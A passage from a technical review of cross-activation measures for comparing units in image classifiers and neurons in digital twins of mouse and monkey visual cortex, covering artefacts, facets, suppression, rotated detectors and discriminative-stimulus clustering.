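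A closer control would scramble the optimised images themselves, though this is a proposal and not established practice for cross-activation. Shifting the waves that make up each image by random amounts keeps the strength of each frequency, including those of a regular checkerboard, but destroys recognisable shapes. Each unit's mean response to the scrambled images then estimates its floor. In the example above, subtracting a floor of 4 gives rows of (6, 0) and (0, 6) and restores the distance of 0.707. The correction is only rough, since activations do not simply add up and a texture detector may respond to a scrambled image because the image still contains the texture it detects.

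Using several random starts helps little with this error, because every start can produce the same artefact. Changing the recipe for the whole layer is more informative. Bladon and Bent obtained almost the same predicted response in the face area from a greyscale image (0.339) as from a colour one (0.343), although the colour image also had an overlay of high-frequency texture. Comparing matrices from two such recipes would show which entries depend on the overlay. This use of the comparison is also a proposal, and greyscale images would not suit units that detect colour.

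### Incidental content

An optimised image can also contain a specific feature that matters little to the unit it was optimised for but strongly excites another unit. Görgün and colleagues give an example from ResNet50, where a late unit detects animal ears. On one photograph, one earlier unit responded to the ears and another to the background, but only the response to the ears contributed to the late unit's activation. They warn that ordinary activation maximisation does not discourage such background features.

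Some content in an optimised image may have raised the target unit's activation only slightly. Suppose that adding grass raises a beak unit's activation from 9.8 to 10 and a grass unit's from 0 to 7. If the beak unit doesn't respond to the grass unit's images, the two rows are (10, 7) and (0, 10), and the distance is 0.462, compared with 0.707 without the grass. The matrix records the grass unit's full response, however little the grass raised the beak unit's activation.

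This error usually produces a high entry in one direction only, but so does a truly general detector such as the fur unit. If many animal images contain the grass, the layer-wise form will also make the animal units look more similar to each other.

Repeating the optimisation from several random starts can reveal content that appears by chance. If the grass unit has activations of 7, 0 and 0 on three images optimised for the beak unit, grass is not necessary to activate the beak unit. If the activation is 7 every time, the grass may still be incidental, because the network may have learned a weak association between beaks and grass.

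Another check is to repeat the measurement with natural top images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always examining dataset examples alongside optimised images. For cross-activation, one could compare the two matrices entry by entry and read the results as follows, although this is a proposal and not published practice:

| Response to optimised images | Response to natural top images | Likely explanations |
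|---|---|---|
| High | High | A shared feature, or context present in both kinds of image |
| High | Low | An artefact, incidental content, or a feature missing from the photographs |
| Low | High | Context found only in the photographs, or a feature that regularisation removed |

Even if a network processes an optimised image much as it processes natural images, the image may not show which feature a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hypothetical dataset in which every cow stands on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass could pass their test of natural processing even if the unit detects only the grass.

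Removing the suspected content is a more direct test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues did this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using photographs that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1. They placed a 90-by-90-pixel square, filled with the average colour of the area it covered, at every position in each photograph and found where it reduced the activation most and least. They then asked people which of these two positions left the activation higher. Participants were right about 67% of the time after seeing either optimised images or natural images that strongly excite the channel, and 60% of the time after seeing neither. People are therefore not very good at judging by eye which part of an image matters, so it is better to measure it.

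One proposal is to apply this to a pair of units by covering the grass in the beak unit's image with a square and recording both activations again. If the grass unit's activation drops from 7 to almost 0 and the beak unit's stays near 10, the grass was incidental. If both drop substantially, as they might when the fur is covered in an image of a dog's body, the units probably share a feature. Because the square adds edges to the image, the researcher should also cover an equally large area elsewhere for comparison. Images optimised for a channel's average activation often repeat the same content across the whole frame. In those cases, it may be easier to optimise a new image for a single position in the channel's map, so that there is less to cover.

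## Errors that come from looking only at the strongest response

An optimised image can misrepresent what a unit does even when it is free of artefacts and incidental content, because it shows only what excites the unit most. It may leave out other things that excite the unit just as strongly, and it does not show what excites the unit moderately or suppresses it. It also shows the feature in only one orientation and position, although the layer may contain rotated or mirrored versions of the same detector. Any of these omissions can change the measured distance between two units.

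### Several preferred features

A classifier's "grocery store" output has to respond to rows of fruit, to a cashier at a till and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these types of image the facets of a unit. They suggest that an ordinary optimisation may build fragments of different facets in different parts of the picture, because nothing specifies which facet to build. It may also produce one facet and omit the rest. Both problems can occur in a unit that represents a single concept, as well as in a polysemantic unit, whose facets are unrelated.

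In the earlier example, the pairwise distance between the cauliflower unit and the mixed unit, which responds to clocks and cauliflower, was 0.160 when half of the mixed unit's images showed cauliflower. It would be 0 if all of them did, and 0.383 if all of them showed clocks. If each random start is equally likely to find either facet, the chance of getting no cauliflower is one in eight with three starts and about one in a thousand with ten.

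In practice, random starts may not reach each facet equally often. Nguyen and colleagues note that when Erhan and colleagues optimised from several random starts in 2009, they usually got the same image, so agreement between images doesn't rule out a second facet. If another unit's responses vary a lot between the images, that is still a reason to look at each image before interpreting the distance.

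One way to search for facets deliberately is to add a diversity term, as *Feature Visualization* does, to push a unit's images apart. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix G, in which G_ij is the dot product of the activation maps of channels i and j. The matrix records which channels are active in the same places, and so captures something like the style of the image. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these matrices, summed over all pairs of images, and the program maximises it along with the unit's activation. For one late unit in InceptionV1, this produced images of several types of ball. The method needs no photographs, but it can separate images in unnatural ways, and it did not cleanly divide footballs from golf or tennis balls.

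Nguyen and colleagues start each optimisation from a blurry average of photographs instead of random noise. For an output unit, they take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class, and for a hidden unit, the 1,000 validation photographs that activate it most. They group the photographs into ten clusters according to the activations they produce in the network, then average the 15 nearest the centre of each cluster. In a version of AlexNet, facets showed no noticeable differences in the first two layers. In deeper layers they differed in pose and colour, and deeper still they showed quite different scenes. Facets are therefore likely to cause most trouble in the late layers, which Bykov and colleagues mainly study.

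Some of the resulting images activated other outputs more than the one they were optimised for. The network's top labels for two of the "grocery store" images were "custard apple" and "fig". The grocery store output would appear close to the fruit outputs on those facets, but presumably not on the shopfront facet. Keeping a separate row in the matrix for each facet and calculating a distance for each would preserve this difference, which an average would lose.

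Separate rows don't correct the columns, however. The mixed unit still responds to both clock and cauliflower images, which makes the clock and cauliflower units look more alike in the layer-wise form. In the three-unit example, they are 0.500 apart with the mixed unit's column and 0.707 apart without it. Correcting this requires splitting the mixed unit itself. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a unit into several "virtual" ones by finding which earlier units contribute to each of its features. Hesse and colleagues point out that these virtual units are not part of the network, which makes optimising images for them difficult or even impossible. *DUNE* (2026) divides the unit's weights among real subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation, so the network behaves as before. Each subunit could then have its own images and column.

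Sparse autoencoders are another option, although the number of parts they find depends on their settings. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The unit split mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose. Gorton presents this as an early example, not as a systematic test.

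### Middling responses

A property of an image can influence a unit without appearing in the images that activate it most. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position matched shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images with the highest "square" logits all showed large squares, and their positions did not reveal this bias. The researchers then drew six images at random from those with a "square" logit near zero. Three showed other shapes, all on the left.

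The network had evidently learned to treat an object on the left as some evidence for a square. A large square probably provides so much evidence that position hardly affects the strongest responses. For the same reason, an image optimised for the "square" output could fail to show the link, and a unit that detects objects on the left would then appear unrelated to that output. Six images are very few, but the network's internal activations also showed a faint grouping by position.

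O'Mahony and colleagues then used middling responses to repair two classifiers. One, a ResNet-50, had to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of its training photographs showed blond men. Among the photographs with logits near zero, they found a cluster of blonde people with short hair and other features that the network associated with men. They retrained only the last layer, on a balanced selection of the middling photographs. Accuracy on the group the network handled worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. For the second classifier, tested on land birds and water birds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%.

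An older method that clusters all the photographs, instead of selecting the middling ones, reached only 53.7% on the worst group of celebrities. The two methods also retrain the classifier differently, so the selection may not explain the whole gap. O'Mahony and colleagues studied only output units and left hidden layers for later work.

Looking only at the strongest response misses more for some units than for others, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a favourable case. One of them, 3b:379, is active in only about 11% of cases across ImageNet. The number of images falls roughly exponentially as the activation rises, so strong responses are very rare. They come from curves that resemble the unit's optimised image, while weak responses come from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. When a researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, the curves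 matched the strong responses well. But the researcher had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the unit weakly.

Multiplying each activation by how often it occurs gives weak responses less influence than counting images does, but doesn't ignore them as looking only at the peak does. The product is that activation's contribution to the unit's expected (average) activation. If a unit's activation is 10 on 1% of images and 1 on another 10%, each group contributes 0.1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379. Some of the remaining 45% is probably labelling error, because a closer look revealed subtle curves in many of the other images. But this is one of the best-understood units in any vision network, and the share that matches the peak is presumably lower for most others.

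The remedy is to sample the whole range of activations. Gorton divides the interval between zero and a feature's maximum activation into ten equal parts and draws photographs at random from each. For cross-activation, one could record every other unit's response to these photographs and check whether the units that respond to those from the top of the range also respond to those from the middle. Optimising a synthetic image to reach half the peak activation is a poor substitute, because the program starts from noise and would probably produce a fainter version of the same pattern, such as a small grey square, rather than the hearts and ovals on the left.

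### Suppression

After a ReLU, a zero in the matrix can have more than one cause. A patch of uniform colour leaves 3b:379 at zero because it contains nothing that excites or inhibits the unit. A curve turned more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation also leaves it at zero, but the pre-activation (the value before the ReLU) is strongly negative. An opposed curve detector and an unrelated unit can therefore both appear at a distance of 0.707.

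Pre-activations distinguish opposed units from unrelated ones, but only after correcting for each unit's average. The average pre-activation of 3b:379 is about −200, so a negative value alone does not show that an image suppresses the unit more than most images do. In an invented example, every unit has a pre-activation of 10 on its own images and an average of −2 over photographs. Two opposed units have pre-activations of −8 on each other's images, and two unrelated units have pre-activations of −2.

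| Values in the matrix | Opposed units | Unrelated units |
|---|---|---|
| After the ReLU | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Raw pre-activations | 0.994 | 0.832 |
| Pre-activations minus the average | 0.949 | 0.707 |

Raw pre-activations make the unrelated units look partly opposed. Subtracting the average corrects this and still keeps the opposed units far apart.

A unit's pre-activation can also hide excitation and inhibition that occur together. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue that the size of a negative value cannot matter to the network, because the ReLU discards it. In their view, inhibition serves to keep a unit from responding to images that would otherwise excite it. They therefore look for "maximally tense" images, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. To find these images, they multiply each activation in the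 preceding layer by the gradient of the target unit with respect to it, which estimates that activation's contribution, and then sum the positive and negative contributions separately.

For 3b:379, both sums were near zero on patches of uniform colour. Both were large on other images, such as those with a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and an opposed curve in another. The pre-activation can be close to zero in either case. Recording both sums for each entry of the matrix, instead of only their difference, would distinguish an image that is irrelevant to a unit from one whose effects cancel out.

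This works less well in deep layers. Hamblin and colleagues found that in these layers the images with the largest contributions tended to be the same for many units, whereas the images that most excited each unit remained distinct. They suspect superposition, in which overlapping features cause interference that the negative weights have to cancel. A large negative contribution in a deep layer may therefore be unrelated to the feature the unit detects.

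Another remedy is to also make images that minimise each unit's pre-activation, which doubles the computation needed to make the images. The relation between exciting and inhibiting images also varies with depth. Hamblin and colleagues compared the ImageNet photographs that excite and inhibit InceptionV1's units most. In the first layer, the two kinds were close to colour-reversed copies of each other, such as orange above black and black above orange. In a late layer, the pairing looked arbitrary. People who had seen the exciting images could learn to pick out the inhibiting ones for the first layer, but not for the late layer.

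In the brain, the lower end of the range seems to be more meaningful. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins of 443 neurons in area V1 and 205 in area V4 of macaque monkeys. Many of these neurons fire steadily even when the monkey sees only a grey screen, so their activity can fall as well as rise. The photographs that most suppressed such a neuron were about as similar to one another as those that most excited it, which suggests that a specific feature causes the suppression. In V4, a photograph's similarity to a neuron's most and least activating images explained on average 23% of the variation in the neuron's predicted response, compared with 4% when random images were used instead.

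The researchers also found that an image that strongly excites one neuron can strongly excite another even when different features suppress the two. These neurons would look interchangeable if their distance were calculated only from the maximising images. Calculating a separate distance from the minimising images would reveal the difference.

Minimising images are of little use for neurons that are nearly silent most of the time. In recordings from such neurons, the photograph that the digital twin predicted would activate them least could rank almost anywhere by actual response. Most of the other evidence in the study comes from the twins' predictions, and minimising images have been tested less on real neurons than exciting ones.

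### The same feature at another orientation or position

A correct cross-activation measurement can also mislead. Curve detectors in the same family barely respond to each other's preferred images when their orientations differ widely. The low score correctly reflects the difference between those images, but it doesn't reveal that one detector is a rotated copy of another.

Such copies are common. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe ten rotated curve detectors, mirror-image pairs of dog-snout detectors, and units that detect the same arrangement of colours in different hues. They also found circle detectors at many sizes, usually in different layers, so a matrix for a single layer would not show the connection. One can check whether two units are rotated copies by rotating images that excite the first and seeing whether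 the second responds as expected.

The same check can become part of the distance. Let g be a rotation and g⁻¹ the rotation that undoes it. If s_i and s_j are the images for units i and j, the two vectors to compare are

(f_i(s_i), f_j(g s_i)) and (f_i(g⁻¹ s_j), f_j(s_j)).

Each unit thus receives its own image unchanged and the other unit's image rotated. Suppose two curve detectors 90 degrees apart each give 10 on their own image and 0 on the other's, for a distance of 0.707. If each gives 9 on the other's image after the right rotation, the vectors become (10, 9) and (9, 10), and the distance falls to 0.053. The calculation is the same for a mirror image, a shift or a change of hue.

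Rotating the images takes no further optimisation. For a layer of 512 units with three images each, 16 rotations require 24,576 forward passes, compared with 768,000 gradient steps to make the images. But the smallest of 16 distances tends to be low even for unrelated units, so every pair needs the same set of rotations and a comparison with pairs that should have nothing in common. Small steps are also useful because, in tests with drawn curves, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change a curve detector's activation dramatically.

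Reporting the rotation along with the distance makes sense because later layers may depend on orientation. Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors excite next-layer curve detectors with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. A family can also lack units for some orientations. Gorton used autoencoders to find curve features at several orientations for which InceptionV1 has no single unit, so the missing copy of a detector may exist only as a combination of units.

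Shifting the image matters less for channels in a convolutional network, because each channel already applies the same weights at every position. It matters more for single neurons, especially biological ones, which respond to different parts of the visual field. But shifting the whole image assumes that a neuron treats every part of its receptive field (the area it responds to) the same way, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found that many neurons do not.

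The study used 20 images per neuron that differed from each other as much as possible while the digital twin still predicted at least 85% of the neuron's peak response to each. When the researchers showed these images to the mice, the neurons gave about 75% of their peak response on average. For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across all 20 versions, while the other part showed different sections of a single texture. These neurons need a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but tolerate shifts of the texture in the other.

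When the researchers applied the shifting texture to the whole receptive field, the neurons responded at only 31% of the level produced by the original varied images. Images with a fixed part and a shifting part reached 86%. No single shift of an optimised image would reveal what these neurons tolerate. Two neurons could also share the same optimised image but differ in which part of it can move.

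Sets of varied images can be used to compare these mouse neurons. If a second neuron responds to all 20 images that strongly activate the first, the two probably share the preferred pattern and the tolerance for change. If it responds only to those closest to the first neuron's peak image, they share only the pattern. Photographs could rarely supply these sets, because only 0.006% of 41 million natural image patches reached 85% of a neuron's predicted peak, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such patches. Artificial networks also contain units that tolerate shifts of a texture, but those units may not divide the receptive field as the mouse neurons do.

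## Images that excite one group of neurons and suppress the rest

A program can also include cross-activations in the optimisation itself, by searching for an image that excites one unit, or one group of similar units, while keeping activity in the rest low. Most work on this comes from neuroscience, where such images could identify a neuron's type in a short experiment. Neuroscientists have also tested whether cross-activations computed in a model hold in a living brain.

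### Digital twins and the problem of position

The digital twins that make these experiments possible usually have two parts. A core, shared by all the neurons, turns the image into a grid of feature values. Each neuron then has its own readout, which consists of a position on the grid and a list of weights. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, write the predicted response of neuron i to an image s as

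r_i(s) = z_i · Φ(s) at (x_i, y_i),

where Φ(s) is the core's output, (x_i, y_i) is the neuron's position and z_i is its list of weights. Many twins then apply a simple nonlinear function that keeps the prediction positive.

Two similar neurons can seem unrelated if their receptive fields are in different places. Suppose two neurons have identical weights, but one has its receptive field at the upper left of the screen and the other at the lower right. An image optimised for the first neuron has its pattern at the upper left, so the second barely responds. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, avoid this by centring every stimulus on the receptive field of the neuron that receives it. In a digital twin, moving each neuron's position to the centre without changing its weights has the same effect. Channels in a convolutional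 network rarely need this step.

### Cross-activation in living mice

Walker and Sinz (2019) tested optimised images on the neurons they were made for. On the first day, they showed 5,100 photographs to an awake mouse and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a digital twin of these neurons and used it to optimise an image for each of 150 neurons. On later days, they showed all 150 images to the same neurons, 20 times each. They did this with five mice, for a total of 750 target neurons.

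The result for each mouse is a cross-activation matrix measured in the brain. Neurons consistently responded more to their own images than to other neurons' images, and each neuron responded above its baseline to only a few images. Walker and Sinz plot the matrix but do not reduce it to a single selectivity score. The most useful number is the correlation between predicted and observed responses, which averaged 0.68. Each correlation covers one neuron's responses to all 150 images, 149 of them made for other neurons, so it tests predictions for a whole column of the matrix. The figure probably understates how well the twin predicts a neuron's average response, because it comes from single presentations, which are noisy.

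Walker and Sinz also compared each neuron's optimised image with four alternatives:

| Alternative image | Neurons tested | Optimised image drove the neuron more | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch (blurred stripes, the textbook stimulus) | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 photographs, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
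| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images usually excited the target neurons more than photographs or Gabor patches did, though photographs came closer. These neurons were a favourable sample, because Walker and Sinz chose ones that responded reliably and that both the twin and the linear model predicted reasonably well.

High selectivity doesn't show that an image is the best one for its neuron. In *Inception in visual cortex*, an earlier report on two mice, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) found that the linear model's images also drove their target neurons more than other neurons, although most neurons responded more strongly to the twin's images. Some of the selectivity may come from position, since each pattern appeared in its target's receptive field.

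The effect seen in mice also appeared in a macaque monkey. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, tested 55 of the monkey's neurons. On average, these neurons responded more to their own images than to the images for other neurons recorded in the same session. This comparison is harder in one respect, because neurons recorded together sat along one probe and often preferred similar patterns.

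### Suppressing other neurons during the optimisation

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, tried to excite one recording site in V4 (an electrode that may pick up several neurons) while holding all the others at baseline. For comparison, they also made images to excite the target without trying to control the other sites.

Requiring the images to suppress the other sites made optimisation much harder. It failed for 21 of 62 target sites, compared with three when the images only had to excite the target. A failure here means that the model predicted no more response to the final image than to random noise. When the researchers showed the images to the monkeys, the selective images pushed 19 sites beyond their highest response to any of 640 naturalistic images, and the images optimised only for excitation did so for 41. But the selective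 images produced less activity at the other sites. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, call this independent control unprecedented but not yet perfect.

Burg and colleagues explain that it is often impossible to excite one neuron and suppress all the others. If a recording contains ten neurons of the same type, no image can excite one of them and leave the other nine quiet. They therefore propose exciting all the neurons of one type and suppressing the other types. But in most brain areas nobody knows in advance which neurons belong together, so the method has to find the groups and the images at the same time.

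### Finding the groups and their images together

Burg and colleagues alternate between two steps, much as the standard k-means method alternates between moving cluster centres and reassigning points:

1. Assign the neurons at random to a few clusters, for example five.
2. Optimise one image for each cluster, so that it excites that cluster's neurons and not the others.
3. Move each neuron to the cluster whose image drives it most.
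4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neuron moves.
5. Split each cluster at random into candidate sub-clusters, run the same procedure on them, and keep the split if it improves the average score over all clusters. Remove empty clusters.
6. Stop splitting when it no longer helps, then optimise the images fully and assign the neurons one last time.

The score for the image of cluster c is

J_c = log [ exp(r_c/τ) / ((1/K) Σ_k exp(r_k/τ)) ],

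where K is the number of clusters, r_k is the average response of cluster k's neurons to this image, and the sum runs over all clusters, including c. The temperature τ, set to 1.6, controls how strongly responses in other clusters count against the image.

In a hypothetical example with two clusters, the image's own cluster responds at 4 and the other at 1. The two exponentials are exp(2.5) = 12.18 and exp(0.625) = 1.87, and their average is 7.03, so the score is log(12.18/7.03) = 0.55. If both clusters respond equally, the score is 0. The score cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however weakly the other cluster responds. With K clusters, the limit is log K.

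The score depends on the differences between responses, so it changes with their scale, whereas the Extreme-Activation distance depends on their proportions. Responses of 10 and 7 give the same score as 4 and 1, 0.55, but doubling 4 and 1 to 8 and 2 raises it to 0.67. For marmoset retina and macaque V4, Burg and colleagues standardised each neuron's predicted responses over the twin's training stimuli so that a few strongly responding cells would not dominate a cluster's average.

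To check the splitting rule with the same numbers, suppose the first cluster is split into two halves whose neurons are identical. Each half's image excites both halves at 4 and the remaining cluster at 1, so each image scores 0.33. The remaining cluster's own image scores 0.83, because the limit is higher with three clusters. The average falls from 0.55 to 0.50, so the algorithm rejects the split. If the halves were different, and each responded to the other's image at only 1, all three scores would be 0.83 and the algorithm would keep the split.

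The temperature needs a moderate value. If it is very low, only the most strongly responding cluster affects the score, so suppressing the others does not improve it. If it is very high, even large differences between the clusters' responses barely change the score. In the mouse retina, any temperature from 0.8 to 12.8 worked about equally well and gave five to seven clusters.

### Results in the retina and in V4

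Burg and colleagues ran the method on digital twins of three sets of recordings. For the retina, they optimised short video clips instead of still images. They measured agreement between runs with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two runs produce the same groups and 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance.

| Recording | Neurons | Groups found | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
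| Mouse retina | 2,448 | 7 | 0.67 (median of 11 runs) |
| Marmoset retina | 167 | 4 | 0.96 (median of 9 runs) |
| Macaque V4 | 1,030 | 12 | 0.53 (one repeat) |

The mouse retina gives the best test because biologists already divide its ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, into types. A separate classifier had assigned the 2,448 cells to 17 types, with some errors. The seven groups mostly correspond to broader families, such as cells that respond when light dims (OFF cells), cells that respond when it brightens (ON cells), and fast and slow ON cells. For two of the three fast ON types, 93% of the cells fell into a single group.

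A method based on a twin cannot separate neurons by a property that the twin has not learned, which seems to explain much of the missing detail. Some of the 17 types differ in whether they prefer a direction of motion, but this twin captures that preference poorly, and none of the optimised clips contained clear sideways motion. When Burg and colleagues retrained the classifier without information about direction or cell size, its accuracy fell from 79% to 49%, and it confused many of the same types that the clustering had merged.

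A separate experiment supports one of the seven groups. This group consists mainly of a cell type that Höfling, Szatko and colleagues had studied with the same twin in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024). The twin predicted that these cells would respond best when green light decreases and ultraviolet light increases, and the researchers confirmed this in isolated retinas.

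Höfling and colleagues also describe ON-OFF cells, for which a single clip per group works badly. These cells respond to both brightening and dimming, so two different clips excite them about equally, and the optimiser finds one or the other depending on where it starts. A unit with two facets presents the same difficulty. Burg and colleagues tried optimising two clips per group and multiplying a cell's responses to them, so that only cells that respond to both score highly. In this trial, one group contained mainly ON-OFF cells, and its two clips showed opposite changes in ultraviolet light.

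In the marmoset, a small monkey, the groups were fast OFF, slow OFF, fast ON and slow ON cells, even though the recording contained only seven ON cells. The four groups probably match known cell types. In V4, the 12 images showed curves and textures typical of that area, but there are no established types to compare them with.

Burg and colleagues also report that their clips identify a mouse cell's group 20% faster than the conventional stimulus. Showing all seven clips nine times takes 1 minute 45 seconds and is slightly more accurate than the conventional stimulus, which takes 2 minutes 12 seconds and reaches 73.5% accuracy. But these results come from a simulation in which the twin used to make the clips also supplied the responses, with realistic noise added, and the task was to recover the groups that the clips themselves define. Both choices favour the clips, so the time saving still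 needs to be tested on real tissue. A clearer practical advantage is that new experiments don't need a twin once the clips exist.

### Real groups or slices of a continuum?

The algorithm assigns every neuron to one group, even if the neurons vary smoothly, so splitting a continuous population can raise the score. In the three-cluster example, suppose the two halves differ only slightly, and each responds at 3 to the other's image instead of 4. Each half's image now scores 0.57, and the average over the three clusters is 0.66, up from 0.55 before the split. The algorithm therefore keeps two groups that respond almost equally to each other's images.

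A program can divide a continuum in many places, so agreement between runs is some evidence that groups are real. Nellen and colleagues tested this with a method called DECEMber, which clusters the weights in the twin's readouts during training, rather than responses to optimised images. After a period of normal training, an extra term pulls each neuron's weights towards one of a chosen number of centres. The researchers reasoned that if discrete types exist, this term should make them easier to identify, and runs should agree most when the number of centres is correct.

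In the marmoset retina, the method recovered the four well-established cell types almost perfectly, with an agreement of 0.96. In the mouse visual cortex, Nellen and colleagues tried from 5 to 60 clusters. The extra term doubled the agreement compared with ordinary clustering, but agreement did not clearly peak at any number of clusters. Giving the term more weight made the clusters look more distinct on a map, but it made the twin's predictions worse and did not increase agreement further. They conclude that excitatory neurons in this area probably form a continuum with some local structure. Well-separated clusters on a map are therefore not reliable evidence of distinct types, since training can create them by removing real differences between neurons.

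Discrete types may still exist there, because the test covers only what the twin's weights represent, and types could differ in their genes or shape. For V4, Nellen and colleagues again doubled the agreement but drew no conclusion about types. The 12 groups found by Burg and colleagues are therefore useful summaries of what V4 neurons prefer, but their number may not mean much.

### Comparing the pictures instead of the responses

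For V4, Willeke and colleagues instead compared the optimised images themselves. In one test, 25 people saw two sets of images side by side, one from nine neurons recorded on the same probe and the other from nine neurons picked at random from different sessions. They were asked which set's images looked more alike, and they chose the same-probe set in 73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The participants were laboratory members who knew what such images were, but they did not know which neurons had produced which set.

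For a larger comparison, the researchers trained a network to place 19,688 images, made for 889 neurons, on a two-dimensional map. During training, the network received two altered copies of each image and learned to place them close together and to keep copies of different images apart. The alterations included rotations of up to 30 degrees and changes of scale and position. The network learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so the choice of alterations determines which images count as similar on the map. Two curve detectors whose orientations differ by 20 degrees would probably land close together, even though each might respond only weakly to the other's images.

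A clustering program then found 17 groups on the map, including groups of images that resemble eyes, grids and combs. Burg and colleagues had found 12 groups in recordings from the same project, which is another reason to treat the exact number with caution. Distances on the map agreed only modestly with the human judgements (a correlation of 0.33 in the expected direction).

Willeke and colleagues checked the groups with a measure much like layer-wise cross-activation. They centred all the neurons' receptive fields in the twin, showed it each optimised image, and compared images by the cosine similarity of the whole population's predicted responses. In all 17 groups, images from the same group produced more similar responses than images from different groups. The map and the responses therefore broadly agree, although both depend on the same twin.

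Looking at two neurons' images can suggest what the neurons share, but it cannot show how either neuron responds to the other's image. The model can also influence the images. Willeke and colleagues note that their V4 groups resemble families of units in an early layer of InceptionV1. But the core of their twin is a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so some of the resemblance may come from the core rather than from the monkeys' neurons. In its assessment, the journal eLife calls the evidence generally solid but asks for more controls to test how much the results depend on the choice of model.

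### Applying the method to artificial networks

Burg et al., Nellen et al. and Willeke et al. all study biological neurons. None of them uses most discriminative stimuli to group the channels of an image classifier, though the algorithm would allow it. A classifier supplies exact activations and gradients, so the method would need neither a digital twin nor confirmation in an animal. One would first standardise each channel's activations on photographs, because the score is sensitive to scale.

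The amount of computation looks reasonable. For a layer of 512 channels in 20 clusters, each round needs 20 optimised images, compared with 1,536 for ordinary cross-activation with three images per channel. But the algorithm repeats the optimisation many times as it reassigns channels and tries splits, so the total saving would be smaller and might disappear.

A discriminative score should also reduce two of the errors that affect ordinary optimised images. If a checkerboard raises every cluster's response by 2, the responses in the first example go from 4 and 1 to 6 and 3, but the score remains 0.55, so adding the checkerboard doesn't improve it. Incidental content lowers the score. In the earlier example, adding grass raised a beak unit's activation from 9.8 to 10 and a grass unit's from 0 to 7. If each unit stands for a cluster, the score falls from 0.69 to 0.55, so the optimiser would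 leave the grass out.

Because these discriminative images suppress other neurons, they are poor probes for measuring similarity. A dog-body unit responds partly to fur, but a discriminative image for it would contain as little fur as possible, because fur also excites the fur unit. Cross-activation on that image would make the two units look less related than they are. It is better to calculate distances with ordinary optimised images, then use discriminative ones to show what separates the resulting groups.

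Polysemantic units would remain a problem, because the algorithm assigns each unit to a single cluster. A unit that responds to both clocks and cauliflower would join whichever group's image excited it more, and the description would omit its other feature. A sensible first trial would use a classifier's logits, whose class names make mistakes easy to see, before moving to hidden layers.

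## Choosing between cross-activation and other similarity measures

A researcher can compare two units in a layer by their cross-activation, the similarity of their weights, or the correlation of their responses to photographs. These measures often disagree. For linear units, one can work out exactly how the three are related, which helps explain why they disagree in deep networks.

### Linear units

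A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so its activation is f_i(x) = w_i · x. Suppose every image must have the same length r, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared input values. A dot product between vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. The optimised image for unit i is therefore its own weight vector, rescaled to length r:

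s_i = r w_i / |w_i|.

Unit j has an activation of r|w_j|c on this image and r|w_j| on its own optimised image, where c is the cosine between the two weight vectors. Dividing the first activation by the second gives c, so normalised cross-activation equals weight similarity.

The pairwise Extreme-Activation distance compares rows of the matrix, which after normalisation are (1, c) and (c, 1). Their dot product is 2c and each has a squared length of 1 + c², so the pairwise cosine is

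2c / (1 + c²).

The pairwise cosine ranks pairs in the same order as c, but it makes positively related units look more alike. For example, weight vectors 60 degrees apart have c = 0.5 and a pairwise cosine of 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

In the layer-wise form, row i contains the weight cosines between unit i and every unit in the layer. Two units with perpendicular weights can then have some similarity because both are similar to a third unit. If three units have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the first two rows are (1, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1, 0.71), and the cosine between those rows is 0.33.

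Response correlation also depends on the photographs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each pair of inputs varies together, the correlation between two linear units is

w_iᵀΣw_j / √((w_iᵀΣw_i)(w_jᵀΣw_j)).

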